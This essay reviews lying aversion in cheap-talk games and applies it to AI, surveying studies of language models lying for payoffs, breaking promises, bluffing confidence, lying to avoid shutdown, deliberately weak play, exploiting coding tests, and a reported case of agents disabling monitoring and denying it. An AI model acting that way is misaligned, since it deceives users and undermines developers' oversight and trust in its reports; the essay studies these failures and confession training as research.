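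The fit depends on assumptions about the people who did not match any type. If they behave like the simplest type half the time and at random otherwise, the model reproduces the correlations closely. If they instead alternate between the two lowest types, it predicts too much communication. Cai and Wang also tried *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players know how others behave but make random errors, and make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff. It predicts a correlation of 0.18 between number and action, almost exactly the correlation in this session. Some overcommunication may therefore come from random error rather than lying aversion or shallow reasoning.

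Experience might help to distinguish the explanations, since people can learn that others see through their lies while their aversion to lying stays the same. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. However, they note that senders came to reveal less and receivers became less gullible in an earlier experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues, which ran for 60 rounds and showed players a summary of past results. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders competed for one receiver's attention and exaggerated more over time. Learning explains these changes more easily than a stable aversion to lying does.

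Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz found evidence in 2007 that some people have scruples about lying. They let receivers pay to punish senders after seeing the outcome. People who punished liars also told the truth more often than quantal response equilibrium predicts, while everyone else behaved on average as it predicts. *Information Asymmetry and Deception* describes one group as preferring to tell the truth and the other as caring only about material incentives, much like the two groups Hurkens and Kartik propose.

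### Asking senders why

*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tested the two explanations directly by asking senders how they expected receivers to respond. In the main part of the experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each student explained her expectations and reasons to her teammate in writing. The computer then picked one teammate's choice at random and carried it out, so both had a reason to give good advice.

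In the main game, the sender learned whether a colour was blue or green and said "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver could bet on blue or green, earning 80 points for a correct bet and 10 for a wrong one, or play safe for 50. When the colour was blue, both players did best if the receiver bet on blue. When it was green, the sender earned 50 if the receiver played safe, 30 if he bet on blue and 10 if he bet on green. In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing from the message and always plays safe. Receivers averaged 57.6 points, a quarter of the way from the 50 for playing safe to the 80 for a correct bet.

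They gained because senders who saw green often revealed it by saying "either". These senders said "either" 53% of the time, "blue" 43% and "green" only 4%, while senders who saw blue nearly always said "blue". So when a sender said "either", the color was green 92% of the time.

Most senders expected receivers to play safe when they heard "either", which is what a sender who has seen green wants most. Such a sender could therefore choose "either" for profit, without any aversion to lying, even though the message is always true. Overall, 85% of messages were the most profitable choice given the sender's own expectations. Only 6% were true even though the sender expected another message to pay more, so lying aversion is needed to explain at most about 6% of messages. Similarly, 95% of the written reasons mentioned payoffs and 6% mentioned wanting to tell the truth for its own sake.

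People may emphasise money because they are trying to persuade a teammate. The game also left little scope for lying aversion to affect messages, because senders who saw green could choose a message that was both true and, they believed, profitable.

A second game had no such message. The sender announced which side of a coin she would play but was free to play the other, and she won if the receiver played the same side as she did. About a third of announcements were true even though the sender expected to lose by telling the truth. Lying aversion could therefore have played a larger role in this game, but receivers could learn almost nothing from the announcements, because senders announced heads 64% of the time when they played heads and 62% of the time when they played tails.

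Lafky and colleagues also gave the same people a die task with recorded rolls. Senders who were honest about the dice told the truth in 89% of their messages in the colour game, compared with 75% for those who lied about the dice. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared groups of participants, but not when they compared individuals, a test that used only 78 senders. In that test, senders who always told the truth in the colour game were an estimated 25 percentage points more likely to be honest about the dice than those who never did, with a standard error of 14 points. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial link.

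Concern for the receiver does not seem to explain the honesty either. Senders knew whether the receiver's pay would depend on the current round, and 81% of their messages were true when it did, compared with 79% when it did not.

Strategic misjudgment therefore seems to explain most of the extra information in games where receivers know the sender's incentives, and lying aversion a small part. Lying aversion shows more clearly in Gneezy's game, where the receiver doesn't know those incentives and a lie will probably work. So how honestly people report die rolls is a poor guide to how much a wary client will learn from an adviser with a stake in the client's decision.

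### When a slight preference for honesty is enough

Economists have also tried to use lying aversion in designing mechanisms. A *mechanism* is a set of rules, such as an auction or a procedure for assigning jobs, that turns people's reports into an outcome. The same rules may have one equilibrium in which everyone is honest and another in which everyone lies. A very small preference for honesty can eliminate the lying equilibrium.

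Suppose two analysts both know whether a stock is good, and both want the client to buy it. They submit ratings at the same time. The client acts only on the second analyst's rating, and he fines her heavily if the two ratings differ. The first analyst's rating affects only whether the second analyst pays the fine.

If neither analyst minds lying, it can be an equilibrium for both to call a bad stock "good", because the first has nothing to gain by changing her rating and the second would be fined if she changed hers. But if the first analyst has even a tiny lying cost, she tells the truth, because lying gains her nothing whatever the second analyst says. The second analyst can predict this, so she also tells the truth to avoid the fine. The honest equilibrium is then the only one left, even if the second analyst has no lying cost.

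Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 2008 that small fines can be enough to eliminate unwanted equilibria if people dislike lying when it doesn't affect their welfare. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen showed in 2012 that one *partially honest* person in a group of three or more can be enough to eliminate them. Such a person tells the truth unless a lie would get her an outcome she prefers. Their result covers any goal under which an outcome is acceptable whenever everyone except perhaps one person ranks it first. Kartik, Olivier Tercieux and Richard Holden (2014) use reasoning like that in the analyst example. Their reasoning works if the designer can punish one person without affecting another.

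These results hold only if the person with the slight preference for honesty gains nothing by lying. If the second analyst offered the first a share of her own fees for a false rating, a tiny lying cost would no longer protect the client.

### "I am an expert"

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested whether this works with people who have a reason to help each other lie. Two workers each report whether they are a beginner or an expert. A principal wants to pay experts more and give them the delicate work. A beginner who claims to be an expert gets a higher salary, which exactly offsets the harder work. Her claim leaves her own payoff unchanged but raises her co-worker's by $2 and lowers the principal's by $2.

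Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone claiming to be an expert. Two beginners get $2 each if both are honest and $4 each if both lie. Changing the rules cannot solve this problem. Brown and colleagues adapt a 1985 result by Rafael Repullo to show that any mechanism that achieves the principal's goal regardless of what the workers believe about each other also has an equilibrium that gives the workers the outcome they prefer.

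In the experiment, 159 people in Texas took the roles of workers and principals. Some workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B". Others faced identical payoffs but had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". In eight of the 14 sessions, workers could also decline to answer. This made a false claim slightly risky, because a beginner who claimed to be an expert earned $2 less if her co-worker declined.

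| Choices offered | Beginners who chose the truthful option | Workers who chose "expert" every time | Bayes factor of an "expert" choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 20% | 67% | 1.2 |
| Typed statements | 65% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Neutral labels, may decline | 27% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Typed statements, may decline | 51% | 14% | 2.4 |

Without the option to decline, typed statements raised the share of rounds with two truthful workers by an estimated 36 percentage points. They also raised the principal's average payoff by $0.90, from $3.27. The option to decline had little effect under neutral labels, perhaps because workers used it so rarely that a false claim cost a beginner only a few cents on average.

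The wording turns a choice into a lie, but it also makes the task clearer, and part of the improvement may come from that clarity. A worker who reads "I am a beginner" can see what the principal wants to know, whereas one choosing between Option A and Option B has to work this out from tables of payoffs. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

About a third of beginners still typed a false statement when they could not decline, although it earned them nothing directly. So for some people, a $2 gain for a co-worker, or the hope of the same favour in return, outweighed any dislike of lying.

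### Why the same cost fails under a strong conflict

In this experiment, lying does not change a beginner's own payoff. If she otherwise cares only about money, any lying cost above zero is enough to make her tell the truth. If lying gained her $1, she would tell the truth only if her lying cost were at least $1. The same comparison of gain and cost explains why, in the yes-or-no example, the word "good" is informative only if the fixed lying cost c exceeds half of g, the gain from being fully believed. It also explains why the top rating conveys nothing at b = 0.5 until the cost intensity k exceeds 0.25.

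A tiny lying cost can therefore select among equilibria that exist without it, but it usually can't create a new one. Vanishing lying costs rule out babbling in the same way when the bias is small. On an open-ended scale, any positive k allows full revelation, but this is only an apparent exception because the lies become so large that their total cost is no longer small.

Rewording the question may therefore help most when the designer can first remove most of the gain from lying. The analyst whose firm earns fees from every sale still has that gain. Making her type "I believe this stock is worth 0.57" would restrain her only if typing a false number bothered her more than losing the fees.

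## Do language models behave as if lying cost them something?

A language model has no income to give up, so a lying cost must mean something different for it. It can be defined as a tendency, produced by training, to report the truth even when a false report would bring more of something the model otherwise pursues. The size of the cost is how much the model must stand to gain before it lies. In experiments, many models report truthfully by default but often stop when given an incentive, an instruction or different wording. There is much less evidence from these experiments on how large the gain has to be.

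Counting truthful answers is not enough to measure such a cost. The model must have the correct information, because otherwise a false answer may be a mistake. It must also respond to the reward when earning it doesn't require a lie. Gneezy's control game checked this for people. Otherwise, a truthful answer may show only that the reward has no effect on the model. Points in a prompt have no fixed value, so even a good experiment measures the cost only relative to the gain.

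### Models as advisors

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each prompt stated the type t (a number between 0 and 1), the bias b and the sender's payoff, and asked for one short message to the receiver. One version of the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff, another said that accurate and honest communication was important, and a third did neither. They made 39,569 calls to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

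A statistical decoder took the place of a receiver and estimated t from each message. It had been trained on other messages by the same model to relate wording to the truth, so it corrected for any regular exaggeration.

The study measures communication by *normalised information*, which is 1 if the decoder's estimate always shows which twentieth of the scale contains t, and 0 if it shows nothing. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

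| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best cheap-talk equilibrium | Sender's loss if it reveals everything | Sender's loss in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 |

People overcommunicate in this game too, but by much less. Some of the gap comes from the measure, because normalised information scores coarse messages low. At b = 0.12 the equilibrium scores only 0.18, yet it removes 58% of the variance of t. The senders' typical losses imply that the models' messages removed about 98%.

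Most messages were bare numbers, equal to the truth, t, plus the bias, b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of them were within 0.002 of t + b. With no bias, every model reported t exactly. Messages were almost equally informative whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoffs.

### The decoder that misread its messages

In another part of the study, the prompt also included the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then often named the correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, depending on the bias. The other four models almost never did.

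The original analysis missed this because its decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to t. Some messages named an interval, such as "Interval 7", while others gave the two ends of an interval or a single value, so the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the correct interval in 80% of its messages, but the original analysis found that it distinguished only two groups of types, with normalised information of 0.17. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues decoded each kind of message separately, they found six groups and normalised information of 0.54. They also compared the stated intervals with the theoretical ones without using a decoder.

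The figures in the table do not depend on this repair, since a straight line works well for messages that are all plain numbers. But the decoder must use the numerical values in the messages. A decoder that used only sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, indicated almost no revelation when revelation was nearly full.

### Why "the truth plus the bias" does not reveal a cost

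Suppose t is 0.5, b is 0.12 and the model sends "0.62". The message may be a false claim about t, or it may be a request for the action 0.62, which would give the model its highest payoff. The prompt did not say that the message had to describe t, so it is unclear whether the model lied under Sobel's definition.

Even if the number is a claim about t, it is consistent with very different lying costs. Under the formulas for an open-ended scale, an overstatement of b implies that k is 0 if the sender expects the reader to take the claim literally, and 1 if it expects the reader to discount the claim correctly. The prompt did not specify which kind of reader to expect.

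The models also gave nothing up by revealing t. Against this decoder, a sender loses b² whether it always reports t or always reports t + b. It loses more if it is vague, as the last two columns of the table show. Because the decoder learns whatever code the sender uses, it in effect supplies the commitment to honesty that cheap talk lacks. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, the sender's loss rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do when being vague benefits the sender.

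### When the client takes the report literally

*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, comes closer to a test. The model reports the position of a red circle on an axis from 0 to 20, and the client moves to exactly the number reported. The prompt says that the model earns most if the client ends up three units to one side of the circle, so a false report can both mislead the client and earn the model more.

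The study tested four small open models. When the prompt gave the circle's position in words, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL reported exactly the number with the highest payoff in all 120 scenes. Gemma 3 4B did so in only 19, but its other reports missed in both directions, which looks more like confusion than honesty. When the prompt added that the client wanted the true position, three of the four models still misreported every time.

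On this evidence, those models have a lying cost close to zero. But the result depended on how the payment was described. The smaller Qwen model almost never misreported under one of the five descriptions. The phrase "You are paid the most when" may also function as an instruction to a model instead of a temptation. Hasani Balyani varied the size of the lie from two to four units but did not vary the size of the payment, so the experiment cannot show at what payment a model would start to lie.

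A language model may appear honest without being reluctant to lie. When the smaller Qwen model had to read the position from a picture, it reported the number that paid most in only 87 of the 120 scenes and told the truth in another 20, even though it had read every picture correctly in a separate test. When it wrote down the position before making its report, the difference between its reports from pictures and from words nearly vanished. Writing down the position would hardly remove a reluctance to mislead the client.

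### Lying on request

The same model shifted its report for all 120 pictures when the prompt explicitly told it to add or subtract three. Instructions can affect a model's reports more than payoffs do, and the best-known comparison of models with people tests the effect of instructions.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report die rolls for them. Higher reports earned the writers more money. Some asked for full cheating, meaning the highest number every time. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and to people paid to follow them. A second experiment used a tax task, in which participants could keep more of their earnings by under-reporting them, at the expense of the Red Cross.

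The models complied with about 95% of the requests for full cheating in the die task and about 60% in the tax task, while human agents complied with only 25% to 40%. Most of the people who refused gave up money to do so, which is a sign of lying aversion. The models showed little sign of it by default. Reminding them that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity reduced their compliance, but the most effective addition was a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. Because the prohibition is itself an instruction, its success doesn't point to an aversion to lying either.

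These results are weak evidence about whether a model would lie to gain something itself, because the models had no stake in the die rolls. The results reflect how strong their training to follow instructions was compared with whatever resistance to lying they had. If a model lies only on request, its reports are about as reliable as the people who instruct it, but a model that lies whenever a false report serves its objective may do so even when its instructors are honest.

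*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measures both kinds of lying in the same task. Eighteen models acted as customer-service agents in 112 cases based on real rules, such as those on airline refunds and security deposits. Before each conversation, a neutral question tested whether the model knew what the customer was owed, and the study scored only cases in which it did. In one condition, the prompt gave a business objective that favoured refusing the customer but never mentioned lying. In another, the prompt told the model to deny the claim and give a false explanation.

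Some models rarely made false claims under the business objective alone, while others did so in several of the eight business areas. An explicit order raised the rate substantially for most models. This is some of the better evidence that certain models tend to stay honest despite an incentive to lie, because the check on knowledge rules out simple ignorance. Further training for honesty also lowered the rate of lying, so developers can strengthen this tendency. However, the objective came from the model's employer, and a model may treat a cost target as a weak instruction.

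### Broken promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied promises instead of reports. They used six standard games, including one in which fishermen share a lake whose fish stock collapses if they catch too much. The prompt gave the model its own public announcement and those of the other players, then asked for its actual choice. Across nine models, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

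The models broke their promises 73% of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, but 38% of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. As in Gneezy's experiment, concern for others could explain the difference without any reluctance to break promises. To separate these explanations, one would need to know how often the models choose the same actions when they have announced nothing.

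Two features of the design also make 56.6% a poor estimate of willingness to lie. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never chose to say anything false. The prompt also told each model that its goal was to maximise its final payout, so a model that broke a promise when doing so was profitable was following instructions. Most of the written reasoning showed no awareness that a promise was at stake. Some kept promises are also weak evidence of reluctance to lie, because models mostly missed harmless gains in games where finding the best choice took more arithmetic.

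In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), models competed over shared resources in a game where they could declare whom they would attack next. Some declarations were false even when the prompt gave no permission to lie. Permission made false declarations more common, but the increase was mainly in bluffs and diversions. It did little to increase attacks on players whom the model had promised to leave alone.

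### Raising the stakes

Few experiments vary what the model stands to lose. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) varies this in a guessing game. The model picked an object from a short list and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation once for each object still possible, and asked in each copy whether that object was the one picked. An honest player would answer "yes" in exactly one copy, so a model that answers "no" in all of them has contradicted itself.

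With no stake, none of the three models did this.

| Model | Denials when a "yes" loses the game | Denials under a threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.3% | 27% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.3% | 42% |

Gemini and Qwen behaved as if lying cost them more than losing a game and, in some cases, less than being shut down. But the threat may simply have made it clearer to them that winning mattered. GPT-4o's zero is even harder to interpret, because it would follow either from a very high lying cost or from a threat that had no effect on the model. The percentages are less precise than they look, because each rests on 300 games that differed only in the objects and their order on the list, and 120 of these used the same five planets.

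Only *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) varies how much honesty would cost. The researchers gave models everyday dilemmas and asked which of two options to choose. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The raise ranged from $1,000 to $100,000. Models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and less often as the amount rose. They favoured it more often when they wrote out their reasoning first.

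A limited lying cost would produce a preference for honesty that weakens as its price rises. But the money in the dilemmas was imaginary and belonged to the person in the story, whereas the small stakes that hardly affected people in die-roll studies were real. The experiment measured what a model recommends, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what it would do under stress. In the example of the raise, the dishonest option was to say nothing, which a lying cost would not penalise.

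They also found that rewording the dilemma or drawing a new answer from the same model turned many dishonest choices into honest ones, but seldom did the reverse. A single answer to one wording of a dilemma is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do.

### How stable is the tendency to tell the truth?

If each model had a single lying cost, the models that best resist lying in one task should also tend to do so in others. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this with nine models, eight of them released in 2026. It has 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an added inducement to deceive, such as a penalty for failure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. A typical task asks the model to report on work that a failed tool has made impossible. Claude Fable 5 judged whether each model misrepresented the facts it had, and agreed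 with human judges 97% of the time on a sample. The table gives deception rates for four of the models, first in the neutral version and then with the inducement.

| Model | Reporting tool results | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2%, then 37% | 2%, then 32% | 2%, then 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9%, then 36% | 20%, then 64% | 58%, then 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6%, then 55% | 5%, then 40% | 3%, then 99.6% |
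| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5%, then 27% | 2%, then 11% | 33%, then 94% |

Inducements raised every model's deception rate in every kind of task, but the order of the models varied greatly between kinds. With inducements, GLM 5.3-Flash had the lowest rate of the nine in the first two columns but deceived in 94% of long tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate when reporting tool results and the second-highest in coding. Models may differ in how strongly they pursue each kind of goal, which would change the order even if their lying costs were constant. Still, a single number per model describes these results badly. The study's deception rates include misleading actions, such as exploiting the tests in a coding task, as well as false statements.

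Some apparent honesty seems to depend on expected consequences. In the simulated marketplace of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models acting for merchants invented product features. Polite requests, strict commands and ethical appeals to be honest made little difference. Only a warning of a penalty to the merchant's reputation reduced fabrication substantially, to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash when the prompt stressed winning. The warning had little effect on the Gemma and Llama models, which still fabricated in 81% and 72% of cases.

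*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines the same dependence in versions of an OpenAI o3-line model saved at different stages of training. The researchers led some copies to expect that graders reward honesty and others to expect that graders reward finishing the task. A version from late in training broke its promises in only 9% of cases when it expected honesty to earn the reward. Its behaviour depended on the expected grading far more than an earlier version's did, and a second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result. A penalty for dishonest answers in training is a lying cost in Kartik's sense. But a model that has learned to anticipate the penalty without acquiring an aversion to lying will be honest only where it expects someone to grade honesty.

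Overall, the evidence supports a default of truthful reporting more strongly than it supports a lying cost. Models usually state what they know when nothing pushes them to lie, and some still do when they have a business incentive to lie. Instructions override this default in most models tested, and stated payoffs override it in many. How easily this happens depends on the model, the task and the wording, so rates of lying in one setting are a poor guide to rates in another.

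An inducement can make a model's report of success much weaker evidence that it succeeded. Suppose a model always reports success when it has succeeded, and that the rates for tool results roughly indicate how often it also reports success when it has failed. A report of success from GPT 5.6-Sol is then about 45 times as likely after a success as after a failure in the neutral version of the tasks, but only about 2.7 times as likely with an inducement.

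## How much weight can an AI's report about its own goals bear?

A developer can usually check a model's report of success against the work itself. A *goal report*, an AI system's statement about what it is trying to achieve or would do, is much harder to check. Suppose a developer asks a model whether its goals differ from the intended ones, and the model answers no. A model with the intended goals would give that answer, but a model with bad goals might also give it to gain people's trust. The denial's value as evidence depends on how often a model with bad goals would admit to them.

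### Fitting the models to goal reports

The AI system is the sender, and the receiver is the developer or whoever else decides how to use it. The type, t, is how far the system's goals differ from the intended ones, so zero is the best value. The receiver's action is how much freedom to give the system. The bias, b, reflects what the system gains by being trusted, such as wider access or avoiding retraining that would change its goals. The system's lying cost combines any aversion to lying it acquired in training with the expected loss from being caught.

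Kartik's model fits the AI case imperfectly. It gives every type the same bias, but an AI with the intended goals has little reason to want more trust than it deserves, so the bias b probably grows with t. Goals also may not lie on a single scale. The developer doesn't know the bias or the lying cost, so it can't work out how much to discount the AI's report the way an equilibrium receiver does. But the developer trains the AI and can change both its goals and its lying cost, which no analyst's client can do.

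Thresholds such as k = b − ¼ therefore can't be calculated for a real AI system. We can still estimate how strongly a report counts as evidence, because that requires only an estimate of how often each kind of model would make that report.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has bad goals. A model with good goals always denies having bad ones, and a model with bad goals denies it with probability q. The Bayes factor of the denial is then 1/q, as in the yes-or-no example. For the last column, suppose instead that 1% of models with good goals wrongly admit to bad ones, which would hardly change the other figures.

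| Chance that a model with bad goals denies it (q) | Bayes factor of a denial | Chance of bad goals after a denial | Chance of bad goals after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.1% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.3% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1% | 91% |

When q is 0.9, a denial lowers the developer's suspicion by less than one percentage point, while an admission raises it by 43 points. A denial has little effect because nearly every model issues one. Admissions are rare, and a model that wants to be trusted has no reason to make a false one. An admission is weaker evidence if the model is confused or if its training rewarded confessing regardless of the facts.

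Asking a model again whether it has bad goals may not help. If the chance that it has them starts at 10%, a model with bad goals denies having them with probability q = 0.5, and each answer is an independent draw, then ten denials reduce the 10% to about 0.01%. But if half of all models with bad goals always deny having them and the other half always admit it, ten denials reduce the 10% only to 5.3%, the same as one denial would. Answers from separate copies of a model are no more independent than repeated answers from one copy if the copies share the same disposition to lie.

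"My goals are exactly as intended" is the highest claim a model can make about its goals, so models with different goals can pool there. A model with slightly wrong goals can round its claim up, one with very bad goals can lie, and one with perfect goals has no stronger statement to set itself apart. A partial admission, such as "I sometimes put finishing the task ahead of following the rules", is more informative, but a developer should consider that it may understate the problem. In Kartik's example with b = 0.5 and k = 1, the analyst who claims 0.79 has a stock worth 0.39.

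### Models that gain by being trusted

An AI agent's report of its confidence in its own work is similar to a report about its goals, and easier to study. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an agent that privately knows whether it is likely to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The user can do the task herself or pay the agent to do it, and the agent keeps the fee even if it fails. She doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she sees how well it performs only if she hires it.

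In the two-round game, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck, so bluffing would not hurt the agent's reputation. An agent that cares mostly about the current fee always reports high confidence. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time if one failure could make the user stop trusting it. An agent may even understate its confidence, because a user who turns it down never sees it fail. In equilibrium, this happens only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

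Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success, so ignorance could not explain a false report. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. A confident report therefore had a Bayes factor of only about 1.8.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in situations where constant bluffing was the only equilibrium. It seems to have held back because it underestimated how likely the user was to accept its reports, rather than out of honesty. When it expected one report to have a higher payoff, it chose that report 95% of the time. But it put the chance that the user would accept a confident report at 68% on average, in situations where she was certain to accept it. A model that predicted users better would probably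 have bluffed more, so this restraint may disappear as models improve.

In another test, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. The game doubled this gap, and answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 87% outside the game.

Knowing about the exaggeration only partly helps. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports literally would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model misreported, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. The experiment assigned the model its payoff, so it does not show that models seek trust of their own accord. But the user in this game learns from failures, whereas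 a developer may not see a failure caused by bad goals until it is too late to learn from it.

A case from October 2026 shows that a deployed agent may deny even something that others can check. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring while moving the program to a new setup, so that it would match a reference version, and then denied to the user that it had done so. In a separate incident, another agent disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

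OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence and said it had no satisfying explanation. The agent's earlier deliberation makes ignorance less likely, but it does not establish what the agent "believed" when it made the denial. A single case also can't show how often such denials occur. The code could show what the agent had done in this case, but a developer has no such record of a model's goals.

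### Training models to confess

Developers can try to reduce q directly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer had been true. Half of the answers were false. None of the conversations involved hidden goals.

The model was tested on four long tasks, with instructions that included a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, although this cost far more. In another, it organised a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The model was then asked whether it had a hidden objective.

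Before the fine-tuning, the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted having one, and further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. It made false admissions at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result, rose from 0 to 0.98. These figures imply that the model still denied a hidden objective about 3% or 4% of the time. If a model with bad goals of its own denied them as rarely, a denial would reduce the 10% suspicion to about 0.4%.

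The model seems to have learned about its own beliefs as well as about admitting errors. Li and colleagues used difficult questions on which the model was confidently wrong. Training it to confess according to the correct answers had little effect on hidden objectives, but training it to confess according to its own beliefs restored much of the effect. This fits Sobel's belief-based definition of a lie.

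The fine-tuned model may have disclosed some objectives because it had become worse at obeying the order to keep them secret, which would make the result less encouraging. When a user's instructions conflicted with its system instructions, it followed the system instructions 61% of the time, compared with 72% before fine-tuning. The objectives were also written in its system instructions, so it could read what it had to confess. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for goals that a model acquires in training.

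*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to add a confession after its answer, listing what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. The model earns a reward for confessing honestly and keeps the reward for its original answer, even if it got that reward by cheating. They compare this to an anonymous tip line.

A model could also try to fool the confession's grader, but they argue that honesty is usually easier. If a false confession passes half of the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as it passes more often than that. They tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to add labels such as "(12)" to sentences that did not have 12 words. The grader got worse at detecting these failures in the answers, but the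 confessions became nearly 100% accurate even though the same weak grader judged them.

In other tests, training made the model more likely to admit that it had failed an objective because of bad behaviour, rather than say it was unsure. The model failed to confess honestly more often because it was confused than because it was deliberately misbehaving. These tests gave the model a reason to misbehave but don't seem to have given it much reason to hide this afterwards, so they are weaker evidence about a model that would lose something by confessing.

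The tip line protects the reward for one answer, but a model that admits to bad goals may expect developers to retrain it. If it cares about keeping those goals, the reward for confessing may not make up for losing them.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6%, and the reporting generalised from instructed to uninstructed misbehaviour.

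### Does honesty hold when more is at stake?

A model has little to lose by admitting to a wrong answer in a quiz. It could lose far more by admitting to bad goals, and the high initial trust in most models makes lying more tempting. Let g be what a model gains if the developer is certain that its goals are good. If the developer starts out 90% confident and every model with bad goals lies, a denial leaves that confidence at 90% and is still worth 0.9g. If all models with bad goals have the same lying cost, a denial conveys information only when that cost exceeds 0.9g. In the stock example, where half of all stocks were bad, the threshold was only g/2.

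Tests that put models under pressure give reason for concern about their reports. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates what models believe from what they say, and finds that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) put open models in 12 kinds of situation that encouraged lying. In one, they told a chess model that it would be shut down and its weights deleted if its rating rose above a limit. The model chose a bad move and then stood by it. In scenarios about hiding abilities, every model lied more than 76% of the time.

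The best reply is that these measurements describe particular models, and that developers can measure honesty under simulated high stakes and train against the failures. People's aversion to lying also held up surprisingly well as stakes rose, at least up to $50. But simulated stakes are informative only if the model takes them seriously. Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5 often shows awareness that it may be in a test and does not always say so. Such tests may therefore overstate how honest the model would be when the consequences were real.

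### Bad goals and weak honesty may go together

An overall honesty rate can mislead for AI models, as it can for stock analysts when the scrupulous ones avoid bad stocks. Suppose 90% of models are honest and 10% have bad goals. When a model denies having bad goals, the chance that it has them is 1.1% if honesty is unrelated to goals, but still 10% if the dishonest models are exactly the ones with bad goals.

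Arghal and colleagues assume that their agent's honesty is independent of its ability, which keeps the model tractable. Assuming that an AI's honesty is independent of its goals would be much riskier, because dishonesty and bad goals could go together. The same faulty training could produce both, or an AI with bad goals could be honest only while honesty is useful to it.

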